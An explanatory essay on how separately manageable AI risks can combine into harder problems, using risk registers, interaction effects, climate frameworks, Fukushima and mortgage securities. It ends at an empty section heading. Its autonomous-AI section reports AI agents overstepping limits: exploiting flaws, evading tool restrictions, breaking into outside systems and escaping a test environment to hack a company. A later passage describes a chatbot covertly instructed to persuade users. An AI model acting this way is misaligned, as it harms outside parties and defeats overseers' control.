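# How AI Risks Interact: When Separately Manageable Trends Combine into Harder Problems

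## Four AI trends and how risk is usually measured

Researchers usually study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) one at a time. Labour economists estimate how much work AI will take over, political scientists test whether chatbots change opinions, and security researchers record what AI systems do when nobody approves each step. How these risks interact is a separate question. Harms that a society could contain individually may be much harder to contain together.

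In an invented example, a region lives largely off office work in insurance claims, bookkeeping, customer service and a few design studios. Over three years, its employers hand most of this work to AI systems. Money once paid as wages now goes to a handful of technology firms based elsewhere, which spend some of it on lobbying. The regional parliament has to choose whether to tax the firms, pay for retraining or wait. Voters discuss the choice with chatbots run by the same firms, and campaigns send them AI-written text messages. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns that already experiment with AI texting to hear from more voters and, sometimes, to persuade them.

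The region might well cope with the job losses if its politics worked normally, and with the lobbying if most people had secure incomes and sound information. Each harm would then be separately manageable, meaning that the region's response capacity (the money, staff, attention, trust and authority it has for dealing with problems) could contain that harm if it were the only one. The region might not be able to contain the harms if they arrived together, and assessments that score each AI risk separately might not reveal this. Both depend first on how far each trend has progressed, and measurements of that progress are easy to confuse with forecasts.

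### Job displacement

Job displacement means that AI does work employers used to pay people to do. One way to gauge it is to give AI systems real paid work and see how much they can finish. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 completed projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the professional, and trained human evaluators compare their results. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's, which in practice means a reasonable client would accept it.

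In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. By July 2026 the top score was 16.1%, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to a Chinese press report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). In November Anthropic published a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, in the results that accompany *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Some of this sixteenfold rise in thirteen months probably comes from better setups around the models. In the July round, 新智元 reports, Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project while its competitors had $50, and a second agent, playing a demanding client, sent faulty work back for correction.

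Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work and projects that require dealing with other people. Every project in the index also starts from an existing brief, while much of an ordinary job consists of finding out what the brief should be. A score of 41.3% therefore does not mean that AI can do 41.3% of jobs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including the two in the title, on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

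The index measures a capability well, but it does not measure job losses. How many people lose work depends on how fast firms adopt the systems, what the systems cost, and whether clients order more of a service once it gets cheaper. Any forecast of unemployment based on a benchmark score therefore relies on assumptions about all three.

### Concentration of power

Power becomes concentrated when a few firms or governments gain influence over decisions that affect everyone, while others lose the means to check them. Investment is the easiest part to measure. In September 2026, the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, looked set to invest around $800 billion within the year, according to Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026). Goldman Sachs, which the article quotes, considers that figure too low. The bank puts AI investment at 1.8% of US economic output in 2026,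 and extrapolates to 2.5% in 2027 and 2.8% in 2028.

The bank also notes that investment in earlier technologies of comparable reach peaked at 2% to 5% of output, so the current sums are very large but not unprecedented. Spending this much can also be a weakness. The main worry in the Clark Center Forum article is that investors have overvalued the industry and that a correction could hurt the whole economy, which would leave some of these companies with less influence than they have now.

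The spending figures support the conclusion that few organisations can afford to build the most capable systems. Showing that those few will also get their way in politics would take other evidence, such as who controls the voting shares, who decides which customers get access to the best models, and how lawmakers act after being lobbied. Investment is at best a proxy for power, and inferring one from the other is conjecture without such evidence.

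### Persuasion

Large randomised experiments on AI persuasion have produced mixed results. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" only for changing people's minds by giving them reasons that they can inspect and reject, whereas manipulation works by deceiving them. AI can do either, and the experiments do not always distinguish between them.

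Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the basic design, a participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A comparison group discussed a non-political topic. The strongest human persuaders in the first experiment were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues, had paid time to prepare and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

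The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters needed about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of checkable claims in the conversation best predicted the shift in opinion. The accuracy of those claims mattered little, since participants could hardly tell true ones from false ones.

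The AI also got people to act. When participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. But among the people Hackenburg and colleagues could survey again five to ten months later, the shift in opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. After four and a half months, the conversations had no detectable effect on a new donation decision.

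Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven models with standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments and found the models more persuasive. In all of this research, participants sit down for a conversation with a persuader, which most people never do outside a study.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters in three US states use it for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everybody) whenever the subject fit naturally. The others kept the normal chatbot, and a randomly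 chosen group of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The hidden instruction shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary), or 0.05 of a point on the survey's five-point scale. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point. If the survey had been a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, the open conversation would have moved the result by 21 percentage points. The chatbot with the hidden instruction would have moved it by 1 point, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

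The effect was small because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and it never mentioned it to 40% of the participants in the hidden-instruction group, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. When the chatbot did bring it up, it usually did so in passing, and participants whose conversations had more openings were no more persuaded than those with few. Some users also noticed. They rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were a little less willing to keep using it, which would be a commercial cost for a company.

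The gap of ten to one probably overstates the lasting difference. The survey measured the effect of the open conversation within minutes, whereas a covert remark might have come weeks earlier, and Hackenburg and colleagues show how much opinion drifts back in that time. When Velez and colleagues looked only at participants who had had an opening in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect on those who received the message rose to 0.14 standard deviations, about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. Participants were not randomly assigned to that group, so the estimate is only suggestive. The study also tested only one restrained instruction on one obscure issue. A determined company could push harder, though it would be more likely to be caught.

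These experiments measure the effect of a conversation on the person who has it, and now also the effect of a hidden instruction over two months. An effect on elections is still only a prediction. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) concluded that there is no real-world evidence of one so far.

### Autonomous AI

Autonomous AI carries out long tasks without human approval of each step. The available measurements are mostly developers' own incident reports. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which its model Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee. In other cases, Claude used link-shortening services to evade limits on one of its own tools. Some of the websites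 belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the practical impact minimal.

Such a collection shows that something happens, but not how often. Two other Anthropic reports come closer to giving a rate, with very different results. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found four cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems, and no others as serious.

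Neither 9 in 43 nor 4 in 481 million is the rate for everyday use. The British runs gave a model without safeguards a task that calls for breaking in. Most of the 481 million transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the model had little chance to reach anyone's system. Searches also miss cases, and an earlier, smaller one by Anthropic had found only three of the four.

Worse incidents have occurred at other companies. According to ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026), about 700 OpenAI agents got out of a test environment and hacked the AI firm Hugging Face. The analysts in that article disagreed sharply about how likely such behaviour is to grow into a lasting loss of human control, which remains a forecast. The likelihood depends heavily on how capable the systems become, and how soon. In January, Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of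 Technology* that AI more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields could be one or two years away, but could also be considerably further off.

### The vocabulary of risk

Risk is the possibility of harm, judged by the harm's probability and severity. Disaster researchers further divide risk into hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response. A hazard is an event or process that can do harm, such as a flood. Exposure is the presence of people or things in its path, and vulnerability is how badly they suffer if it reaches them. Response is what people do to prevent or limit the damage, though a clumsy response can cause more.

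In the covert chatbot experiment, the hazard was the hidden instruction. Exposure was the 51-percentage-point increase the instruction caused in the share of participants who encountered at least one persuasive conversation. Vulnerability was the shift among people who encountered one because of the instruction. Velez and colleagues estimated that shift at 0.068 standard deviations by dividing the overall effect of about 0.034 by 0.51. Separating exposure from vulnerability is useful because a chatbot twice as convincing would do about the same harm as one that finds twice as many openings, but the two call for different countermeasures. After its hacking tests, the UK institute reduced only exposure, by no longer making internet access standard in them, which doesn't require changing the model.

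To compare risks, analysts often calculate an expected loss, the average loss over all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

E[L] = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ

Here p is the probability of an outcome and L is the resulting loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the region from the opening case has a 70% chance of losing nothing to office automation, a 25% chance of losing $100 million and a 5% chance of losing $2 billion. The expected loss is $0 + $25 million + $100 million, or $125 million. Four-fifths of that comes from the least likely outcome, so a small error in the 5% can matter more than a larger one in the 25%.

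Most organisations lack the data for such a sum and keep a list instead, often under the name of a risk register. Each risk gets a row, somebody rates its probability and its severity from 1 to 5, and the product is its score. The region's list might look like this (all scores are invented for illustration):

| Risk | Probability | Severity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job displacement | 4 | 3 | 12 |
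| Concentration of power | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Covert persuasion | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Harm from autonomous AI | 2 | 4 | 8 |

If the region takes special measures only for scores of 15 or more, it takes none here. The method is cheap, requires people to write down their judgments, and makes an official responsible for each risk. But it is crude, because a severity of 4 may represent a loss a hundred times as large as a severity of 3, and multiplying the ratings ignores that.

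The larger difficulty for the region, though, is the officials' assumptions. They rated the severity of job displacement at 3 on the assumption that there would be a retraining programme. Parliament has to vote for that programme against the wishes of firms whose influence is listed in the second row, and voters have to want it after the debate described in the third row. Each rating may be reasonable if the other three problems stay small, but the table has no column for that condition.

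## What it means for risks to combine

To fill that missing column, the region's officials would have to compare the harm the four problems do together with the harm each would do alone. The difference is the interaction effect. For two harms, A and B, it is:

I(A, B) = H(A and B) − H(A alone) − H(B alone)

Here H is the harm compared with a world in which neither A nor B happens. Suppose A alone does 10 invented units of harm, B alone does 15, and both together do 40. The interaction effect is 40 − 10 − 15 = 15. If it were zero, the combined harm would equal the sum of the separate harms.

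The interaction effect can also be negative. Suppose automation would destroy office jobs worth 10 units and an employer's move abroad would destroy jobs worth 15. If many of these are the same jobs, the two events together might destroy jobs worth only 18, because each job can be lost only once. The interaction effect is then 18 − 10 − 15 = −7, and an official who adds the two estimates will overstate the damage.

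Epidemiologists use the same subtraction for causes of disease. Course slides from the University of California, San Francisco (2017) apply it to lung cancer. The risk per 1,000 is 1.1 for non-smokers not exposed to asbestos, 6.7 for non-smokers exposed to it, 9.5 for smokers not exposed to it and 45 for smokers exposed to it. Subtracting both 9.5 and 6.7 from 45 removes the background risk of 1.1 twice, so the formula adds it back once: 45 − 9.5 − 6.7 + 1.1 = 29.9. About two-thirds of the risk for smokers exposed to asbestos therefore comes from the combination.

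That conclusion depends on adding the two effects. In the same data, asbestos multiplies a non-smoker's risk by about six, and smoking multiplies the background risk by almost nine. If the two effects multiplied each other, the joint risk would be about 58 per 1,000. The actual figure is 45, so the interaction is negative when measured by multiplication, even though it is positive when measured by addition. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guideline for medical researchers, warns that neither comparison points to a particular biological mechanism. *On the evolution of concepts* (Pearce and Greenland, 2022) also notes that researchers who called the excess over addition "synergy" left it unclear what they meant. Addition is still the better choice for most policy questions, because a government has to deal with the total number of patients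 or lost incomes.

### Dividing up the extra harm

The share of the 40 units attributed to A depends on whether A or B comes first. If A comes first, it adds 10 and B then adds 30. If B comes first, it adds 15 and A then adds 25. The extra 15 is attributed to whichever harm comes later, and if both arrive at once, the measurements give no reason to prefer either division.

Jansma (2026), in *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling*, therefore separates decomposition from attribution. The measurements are enough to find the interaction effect (decomposition), but assigning it to individual factors (attribution) also takes a rule. One such rule from game theory, the Shapley value, averages each factor's contribution over all possible orders in which the factors can be added. This is the same as splitting every interaction effect equally among the factors involved,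 so A gets 17.5 units and B gets 22.5.

The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total, a factor that never changes anything gets zero, and two factors with identical effects get identical shares. The fourth condition is that if analysts divide up lost income and illness separately, each factor's two shares add up to the share it would get if they divided both together. Splitting the 40 units in proportion to the separate harms, which gives 16 and 24, breaks this last condition. *Geographical balancing of wind power decreases storage needs* (2022), a study of European electricity, describes the equal split as only "one possibility".

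Officials often don't need to divide the harm between A and B. They need to know how much harm they would avoid by preventing one while the other goes ahead, which is 25 units for A and 30 for B. These reductions add up to 55, more than the total harm, because preventing either one also removes the extra 15. If two departments each claim their full reduction, they count those 15 units twice.

Adding more factors quickly increases the computation required. Jansma used a simple climate model with 14 factors, including carbon dioxide, methane and volcanic activity, to calculate how far and for how long warming would exceed 2°C by 2100 in a high-emissions scenario. All factors together produced 141.3 degree-years above the limit. The separate effects summed to only 108.85, so 23% of the total came from combinations. The 2°C limit helps explain this, because a gas that alone warms the planet by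 one degree adds no degree-years above the limit, but once carbon dioxide has pushed the temperature past it, all additional warming counts.

Jansma ran the model for all 16,384 combinations of the 14 factors to get exact figures. The four AI trends have only 16 combinations, with 11 possible interaction effects (six for pairs, four for groups of three and one for all four). But nobody can rerun a society to test them, so estimates for AI have to come from historical cases, comparisons between places, models and expert judgment, which are all much weaker evidence.

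### Risks that aggregate, compound or cascade

Climate researchers have studied combined risks for longer than AI researchers have, but their terms are inconsistent. Simpson, Mach and colleagues (2021), in *A framework for complex climate change risk assessment*, examined three special reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that summarises climate research. The panel had defined two terms for complex risk, "compound risk" and "emergent risk". Its reports used at least a dozen others without defining them, and the choice of term usually depended on who wrote the passage. This makes it hard to combine findings from different chapters.

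Simpson and colleagues suggest three terms instead. Risks aggregate when independent events coincide. Carbon Brief's *How to assess the multiple interacting risks of climate change* (2021), a summary of the framework for general readers, gives the example of an earthquake and a drought in the same area. Risks compound when they affect each other, as when a tropical storm drives people into evacuation centres where they can catch Covid-19. Risks cascade when one triggers others, as when drought kills trees, which raises the risk of wildfires, which then raise the risk of landslides.

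Carbon Brief uses "compounding" for interactions that make the overall risk more severe. Simpson and colleagues also use it for interactions that lower risk. They describe how drought and heat in the summer of 2018 cut some harvests in Central and Northern Europe by up to half, while Southern Europe had more rain than usual and its good harvests prevented larger price rises. The rain in the south was a benefit, so this was not strictly a negative interaction effect between two harms, but anyone who had looked only at the north would have overestimated the rise in food prices.

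The framework also has three categories of increasing complexity. A category 1 assessment considers one driver each of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response. For Europe's railways in 2018, these were the extreme heat, how long the tracks were exposed to it, how much heat they could tolerate, and restrictions on shipping, an alternative to rail. In category 2, several drivers of each kind can interact. For example, heat, drought and strong winds together caused wildfires that killed more than 100 people in the Greek region of Attica, and poorly coordinated firefighting and evacuation made the disaster worse.

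Category 3 adds interactions between different risks. During the drought of 2015 to 2018, Cape Town, a city of four million, came close to running out of water. The authorities acted late, partly because declaring a disaster was politically risky. Wealthy households then installed their own water supplies and bought less from the city, which also stood to lose income from tourism. The city's budget suffered just as officials were considering expensive projects such as desalination. No planning scenario from before the drought included this combination.

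The households in Cape Town protected themselves but weakened the city's finances. For this reason, Simpson and colleagues count responses as a source of risk, whereas earlier climate assessments had mostly discussed them separately, as ways to reduce it. The response may also come from another field, as when growing crops for fuel to limit climate change makes food scarcer. Decision-makers sometimes knowingly accept such a side effect because it falls on somebody else.

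All of this helps people describe a risk, but not estimate its size. The case studies illustrate the categories but do not test whether a category 3 assessment would have predicted events better. Simpson and colleagues recommend scenario planning, stress tests and regular updates, and accept that many assessments will have to start in category 1.

### Polycrisis and its critics

A polycrisis is a set of causally linked crises in several global systems, which together do more harm than they would separately. Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern coined the word in the 1990s, and it became fashionable at the World Economic Forum's January 2023 meeting in Davos. In *Global polycrisis* (2024), Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues tried to turn it into a research concept.

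Slow stresses and fast triggers can explain a crisis in a single system. Stresses build up over years and make the system less able to recover from a disturbance. A trigger then pushes it out of its normal state. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks had traded opaque securities based on overpriced housing and had become heavily dependent on one another. The collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers was the trigger. With less stress in the system, the same bankruptcy might have done little damage beyond the bank itself.

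Crises in different systems can become linked along three pathways, which Lawrence and colleagues adapt from research on ecosystems:

- Common stresses weaken several systems at once. An ageing population raises the cost of healthcare and also shrinks the workforce.
- Domino effects run from one system to another. The Covid-19 pandemic led governments to spend heavily, which contributed to inflation.
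- Feedbacks between systems return to where they began. A pandemic overwhelms hospitals, and overwhelmed hospitals make the pandemic worse.

They also allow for common triggers. Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the resulting sanctions set off crises in both energy and food.

Many commentators have dismissed "polycrisis" as a buzzword, and the headline of a Vox article by the international relations scholar Daniel Drezner called it one. Drezner also objects to the argument behind the term. In *So you're worried about a polycrisis*, he accepts that a more connected world may be vulnerable to a connected catastrophe. But he thinks that some of the argument repeats the fears of the 1970s about population growth and scarce resources, and that much of the rest is just about climate change. He also suspects that it relies on powerful harmful feedbacks that may not exist.

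*Is “Polycrisis” the Right Word for Our Times?* (Resilience, 2023) quotes Drezner at greater length. Following the economist Noah Smith, he argues that economies and political systems have many mechanisms that counteract shocks. For example, container ships and computer chips were scarce in 2021, but soon afterwards there was a glut of both. He also worries that talk of a polycrisis makes people feel helpless. Asher Miller, who wrote the article, replies that societies often solve such problems by making themselves more complex, which leaves them less able to withstand later shocks.

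Lawrence and colleagues concede part of the objection, calling the term a buzzword with little content so far, and present their framework as the remedy. They reject the comparison with the population fears of the 1970s as a misrepresentation. In *Why so much is going wrong at the same time*, Homer-Dixon disputes the broader claim that societies have coped before and will cope again. Humanity uses six times as much energy as in 1950, container traffic has more than tripled since 2000, and much of the world relies on the same few crops, financial instruments and operating systems. He argues that failures spread easily through systems that are both highly connected and highly uniform, much as a blight spreads through a field of identical corn.

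This is a good reason not to rely too much on past recoveries, but it does not show that harmful feedbacks outweigh the mechanisms Drezner describes. *Earth's polycrisis is no mere illusion*, a reply to other critics by Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and Janzwood, claims that today's crises do far more harm together than they would in isolation. Its evidence is that warming is speeding up, that outbreaks of animal-borne disease are becoming more frequent, and that warming makes such outbreaks more likely. This shows that risks are growing and that two of them are linked, but not how much harm their interaction adds. Estimating that would also require knowing how much harm each crisis would have done without the others.

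Drezner's doubt about feedbacks remains reasonable, because Lawrence and colleagues' diagrams show only harmful, reinforcing loops. In one, economic turmoil helps populist leaders gain power, who then cut ties with the world economy and cause more turmoil. Voters might also throw such leaders out, but the diagram omits that possibility, so it can't show which outcome is more likely.

### Four ways for harms to combine

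Both frameworks put together some things that call for different countermeasures. "Compound" covers almost any influence of one risk on another. "Domino effects" include a crisis that sets off another as well as one that aggravates a crisis already under way. A government can prevent the former by breaking the chain, but in the latter case the other crisis would have come anyway, and the government needs reserves to deal with it. It is more useful to distinguish four ways for harms to combine (the examples are invented):

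| Way of combining | What happens | Example from the region |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cause | A condition makes several harms more likely, without any of them causing another | Cheaper AI models make both office automation and mass political texting affordable |
| Cascade | One harm triggers another, which may trigger more | Dismissed clerks stop paying their mortgages, and a local bank fails |
| Feedback loop | A chain of effects returns to its starting point and reinforces or dampens the first change | Technology firms lobby against a tax, keep more profit and spend some of it on more lobbying |
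| Weakened response capacity | One harm uses up or damages what society needs to deal with another | Unemployment benefits take the money meant for investigating incidents with autonomous AI |

A single case can involve all four. Simpson and colleagues describe Caribbean fishing communities where warmer seas are a shared cause of damage to coral and fish stocks. As catches fall, fishers move into shallow water and use methods that harm the reefs. Healthy reefs absorb about 97% of wave energy, so losing them exposes the coast to hurricanes, which is a cascade. The same methods further reduce the number of fish, creating a feedback loop. The fishers also use up their savings, which weakens their response capacity by leaving them less able to rebuild after a hurricane, though it doesn't make one any more likely.

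A shared cause makes two harms more likely to occur together, but it doesn't necessarily produce an interaction effect, because the total harm may still be the sum of the two. Weakened response capacity can make the joint harm larger than that sum, even if the two events are statistically independent.

Events with unrelated causes can still interact when they coincide. If an earthquake and a drought affect different people and call for different kinds of help, the interaction effect is probably close to zero. But if the earthquake breaks the pipes that were supposed to bring water to the drought area, the joint harm is larger than the sum of the harms each would have caused alone. Two events interact in this way if the total damage would have been smaller had they happened ten years apart.

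Sometimes an apparent combination is one harm described twice. Suppose the region's officials add a row for "falling demand for office workers" next to "job displacement", and estimate 10 units of harm for each. If both rows refer to the same lost jobs, the total is still 10, and the formula gives an interaction effect of 10 − 10 − 10 = −10. An interaction effect that cancels an entire row is a strong sign that the row is redundant. Partial overlaps are more common and harder to notice. A row for "inequality", for example, would include some of the harm from job displacement and some from other sources. Scoring risks separately can overstate the total as well as understate it.

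Interactions between AI systems are also different from interactions between AI risks. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) studies harm that emerges when AI agents interact. In one scenario, the herd behaviour of AI agents trading electricity in a smart grid makes the market unstable. This is a single risk however many agents take part, and it would take up one row in the region's list. Job displacement and covert persuasion could combine through voters and parliaments even if no AI system ever communicated with another. The two kinds of interaction can also occur together, for instance if trading agents cause a blackout in a region that has just cut its emergency services.

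Darius and colleagues call a risk systemic if it could affect a large part of society. In most risk research, systemic risk means that a local failure spreads through a whole system. A slow rise in unemployment across all regions could fit the first definition but not the second.

### When a harm is separately manageable

With these distinctions, "separately manageable" can be defined exactly. Let C be a society's response capacity, and let D(A) be the capacity needed to keep harm A below a level the society will tolerate. A is separately manageable if D(A) ≤ C when no other harm is present. Harms A and B are jointly manageable if D(A and B) ≤ C′, where C′ is the capacity left when both are present.

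Suppose, again with invented numbers, that A demands 10 units and B demands 15. Both are separately manageable for any society with a capacity of at least 15, but they can become unmanageable together in three ways:

| Capacity before | Joint demand | Capacity when both are present | Reason for the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25 | 20 | The demands add up to more than the capacity |
| 30 | 40 | 30 | The combination creates 15 units of extra demand |
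| 30 | 25 | 20 | One harm destroys 10 units of capacity |

Treating capacity as a single number is a simplification, because money cannot always replace trust. A well-funded health ministry, for example, may still fail if people ignore its advice. Strictly, a harm is separately manageable only if each part of the capacity is sufficient. Whether a harm is manageable also depends on the place, the time and how much harm people tolerate, so two people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether 8% unemployment is manageable. A society that could contain a harm may also fail to do so because it makes bad decisions or because nobody tries.

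In the first row of the table, the demands have no interaction effect, since 25 is 10 plus 15. The uncontained harm does have one, because it is zero for A alone, zero for B alone and 5 units for both. Harm goes uncontained only when the total exceeds the capacity of 20, just as a gas's contribution can be zero below Jansma's 2°C limit and count in full above it. Officials who compare each harm separately with the full capacity will approve both.

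## Shared causes that make several risks strike together

How often that mistake does damage depends on how often the two harms arrive together. A shared cause can make this much more common, but it does not by itself raise the total expected loss, as Sienicki and Sienicki explain in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026). For any losses in the same units and over the same period, with nothing counted twice:

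E[L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ] = E[L₁] + E[L₂] + … + E[Lₙ]

The equation holds whether or not the losses are independent. If cheaper AI models make both job displacement and covert persuasion more likely in the same years, the region's officials can still add the two expected losses. But each estimate has to account for the possibility that the other harm also occurs. If unemployment makes voters easier to persuade, an assessment of persuasion alone will give too low a figure, and the total will be too low as well.

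### What dependence changes

Suppose, with invented numbers, that harms A and B each have a 10% chance of occurring in a given year. If they are independent, the chance of both is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Now suppose that a shared condition holds with 20% probability. Each harm has a 42% chance when it holds and a 2% chance otherwise. The overall chance of each harm is still 10%, because 0.2 × 0.42 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.10. But if the condition is the only link between the harms, the chance of both is:

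0.2 × 0.42² + 0.8 × 0.02² = 3.56%

| | Independent harms | Harms with a shared condition |
|---|---|---|
| Neither occurs | 81% | 83.6% |
| Exactly one occurs | 18% | 12.9% |
| Both occur | 1% | 3.56% |
| Expected loss if one costs 1 and both cost 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Expected loss if one costs 1 and both cost 5 | 0.23 | 0.31 |

If the losses from the two harms just add up, dependence between them leaves the expected loss at 0.20. If each harm alone causes a loss of 1 but both together cause a loss of 5, the interaction effect is 5 − 1 − 1 = 3, and the expected loss is 0.20 plus three times the probability that both occur. Dependence therefore changes the expected loss only when there is an interaction effect. If that effect is negative, as when two harms destroy the same jobs, dependence lowers the expected loss.

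The chance of at least one harm falls from 19% to 16.4% because the two harms now occur in the same year more often. A society that can cope with only one of them at a time would have more years without either harm, but it would be overwhelmed more than three times as often. People would be slow to learn this from experience. Even with the shared condition, there is a 48% chance that 20 years pass without both harms occurring in the same year, assuming that each year is independent of the last.

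### The Fukushima accident

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut all external power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The three running reactors shut down automatically, and diesel generators started powering the cooling systems. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami hit the plant, where the ground around the first four reactors was at 10 metres. The wave was about 13 metres high according to the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014), or 14 to 15 metres according to the American Nuclear Society. Water ruined pumps, distribution panels, batteries and generators. According to the National Research Council's timeline, reactors 1, 2 and 3 lost their generators within about four minutes of one another. All three melted down within 72 hours.

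The Fukushima Daiichi plant had duplicates of its most important electrical equipment. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), judged the power systems robust against single failures, but much of the equipment was in low-lying rooms that one flood could reach. More generators in dry places would not have been enough, because the water also ruined the switchgear needed to distribute their power.

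The earthquake affected four other nuclear plants on the same coast, which makes a rough comparison possible:

| | At least one external power line survived | All external power lost |
|---|---|---|
| Main site stayed dry | Onagawa: safe shutdown | Tokai Daini: safe shutdown on diesel generators |
| Water flooded parts of the main site | Fukushima Daini: safe shutdown within four days | Fukushima Daiichi: three meltdowns |

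Neither the power cut nor the flood alone caused a meltdown. At Fukushima Daini, workers replaced damaged pumps and laid almost 9 kilometres of temporary cable, and their instruments worked because one external line and the batteries had survived. The flood there was also shallower, so the external line does not fully explain the difference between the two Fukushima plants. Still, the four outcomes are consistent with a large positive interaction effect.

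The earthquake was the shared cause of the power cut and the wave, so Fukushima Daiichi needed its generators just when a flood was most likely. The wave, another shared cause, made the generators, batteries and pumps fail. A cascade followed in which the reactors lost cooling, overheated and released hydrogen that exploded.

Four months earlier, a safety review had put the frequency of core damage at reactor 1 at 3.9 × 10⁻⁸ per year, or once in about 26 million years. The calculation assumed a 95% chance of restoring external power within 30 minutes and that a reactor without power could draw power from its neighbour. Both assumptions are reasonable for a fault in one reactor, but not for an event that hits the whole coast. The review left out floods and tsunamis, which Japanese rules did not require it to consider.

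According to the IAEA, even a basic tsunami assessment would have given a frequency above 1 in 10,000 per year, more than 2,500 times the published figure. The IAEA wrote this with hindsight, but some of the evidence was already available. In 1991, a corroded pipe had leaked seawater into a generator room at reactor 1. Research from 2001 on a tsunami in the year 869 suggested that waves that large returned every 800 to 1,100 years. TEPCO, the plant's operator, later explained that the uncertainties were large and there was no established method for such an assessment. The IAEA did not accept this, because analysts can report a wide range instead of leaving the tsunami out, which amounted to giving it a probability of zero.

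Simply adding more backups would have done little against the flood. The one generator that kept reactors 5 and 6 safe was air-cooled, and both it and its distribution panel stayed dry. Engineers have methods for finding such shared weaknesses in advance, but these only help if the analyst includes the event that would expose them.

### Mortgage securities in 2007 and 2008

The rating agencies that assessed American mortgage securities considered that defaults might coincide but underestimated how strongly. Banks had bundled mortgages into securities and divided these into slices called tranches. Holders of the top tranche were paid first, and holders of the lower tranches bore the first losses. When the lower tranches became hard to sell, banks bought them from many securities and bundled them into collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which they also divided into tranches. According to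 the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, a US government inquiry, most of these new tranches received the highest rating, triple-A, although the CDOs consisted mostly of low-rated tranches. The Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* reports that the agency Moody's alone rated $736 billion of CDOs between 2000 and 2007.

This can work if the underlying securities fail for separate reasons. In an invented example, ten bonds each have a 10% chance of default, and the top tranche loses money only if at least five default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is 0.16%. If the bonds depend on the shared condition from the example above, it is 8.4%, about 50 times as high. The same condition made two harms less than four times as likely to occur together. The more components that must fail together before a system does harm, the more an assumption of independence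 can understate the danger.

Each bond is as safe as before, and the expected number of defaults is still one, so somebody who owns all ten bonds has the same expected loss in both cases. But the top tranche is far riskier than its rating suggests. For real mortgages, the shared condition was the housing market. Mortgage defaults rose sharply from 2006, and falling house prices affected borrowers all over the country, so mixing mortgages from different places protected investors less than they had expected.

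The case is a less clean test of the concept than Fukushima, because underestimated correlation does not explain all of the losses. The agencies also underestimated how many mortgages would default. In the wider crisis, losses cascaded between banks, which can make a moderate loss severe without any mistake about correlation.

### Competition and common models as shared causes

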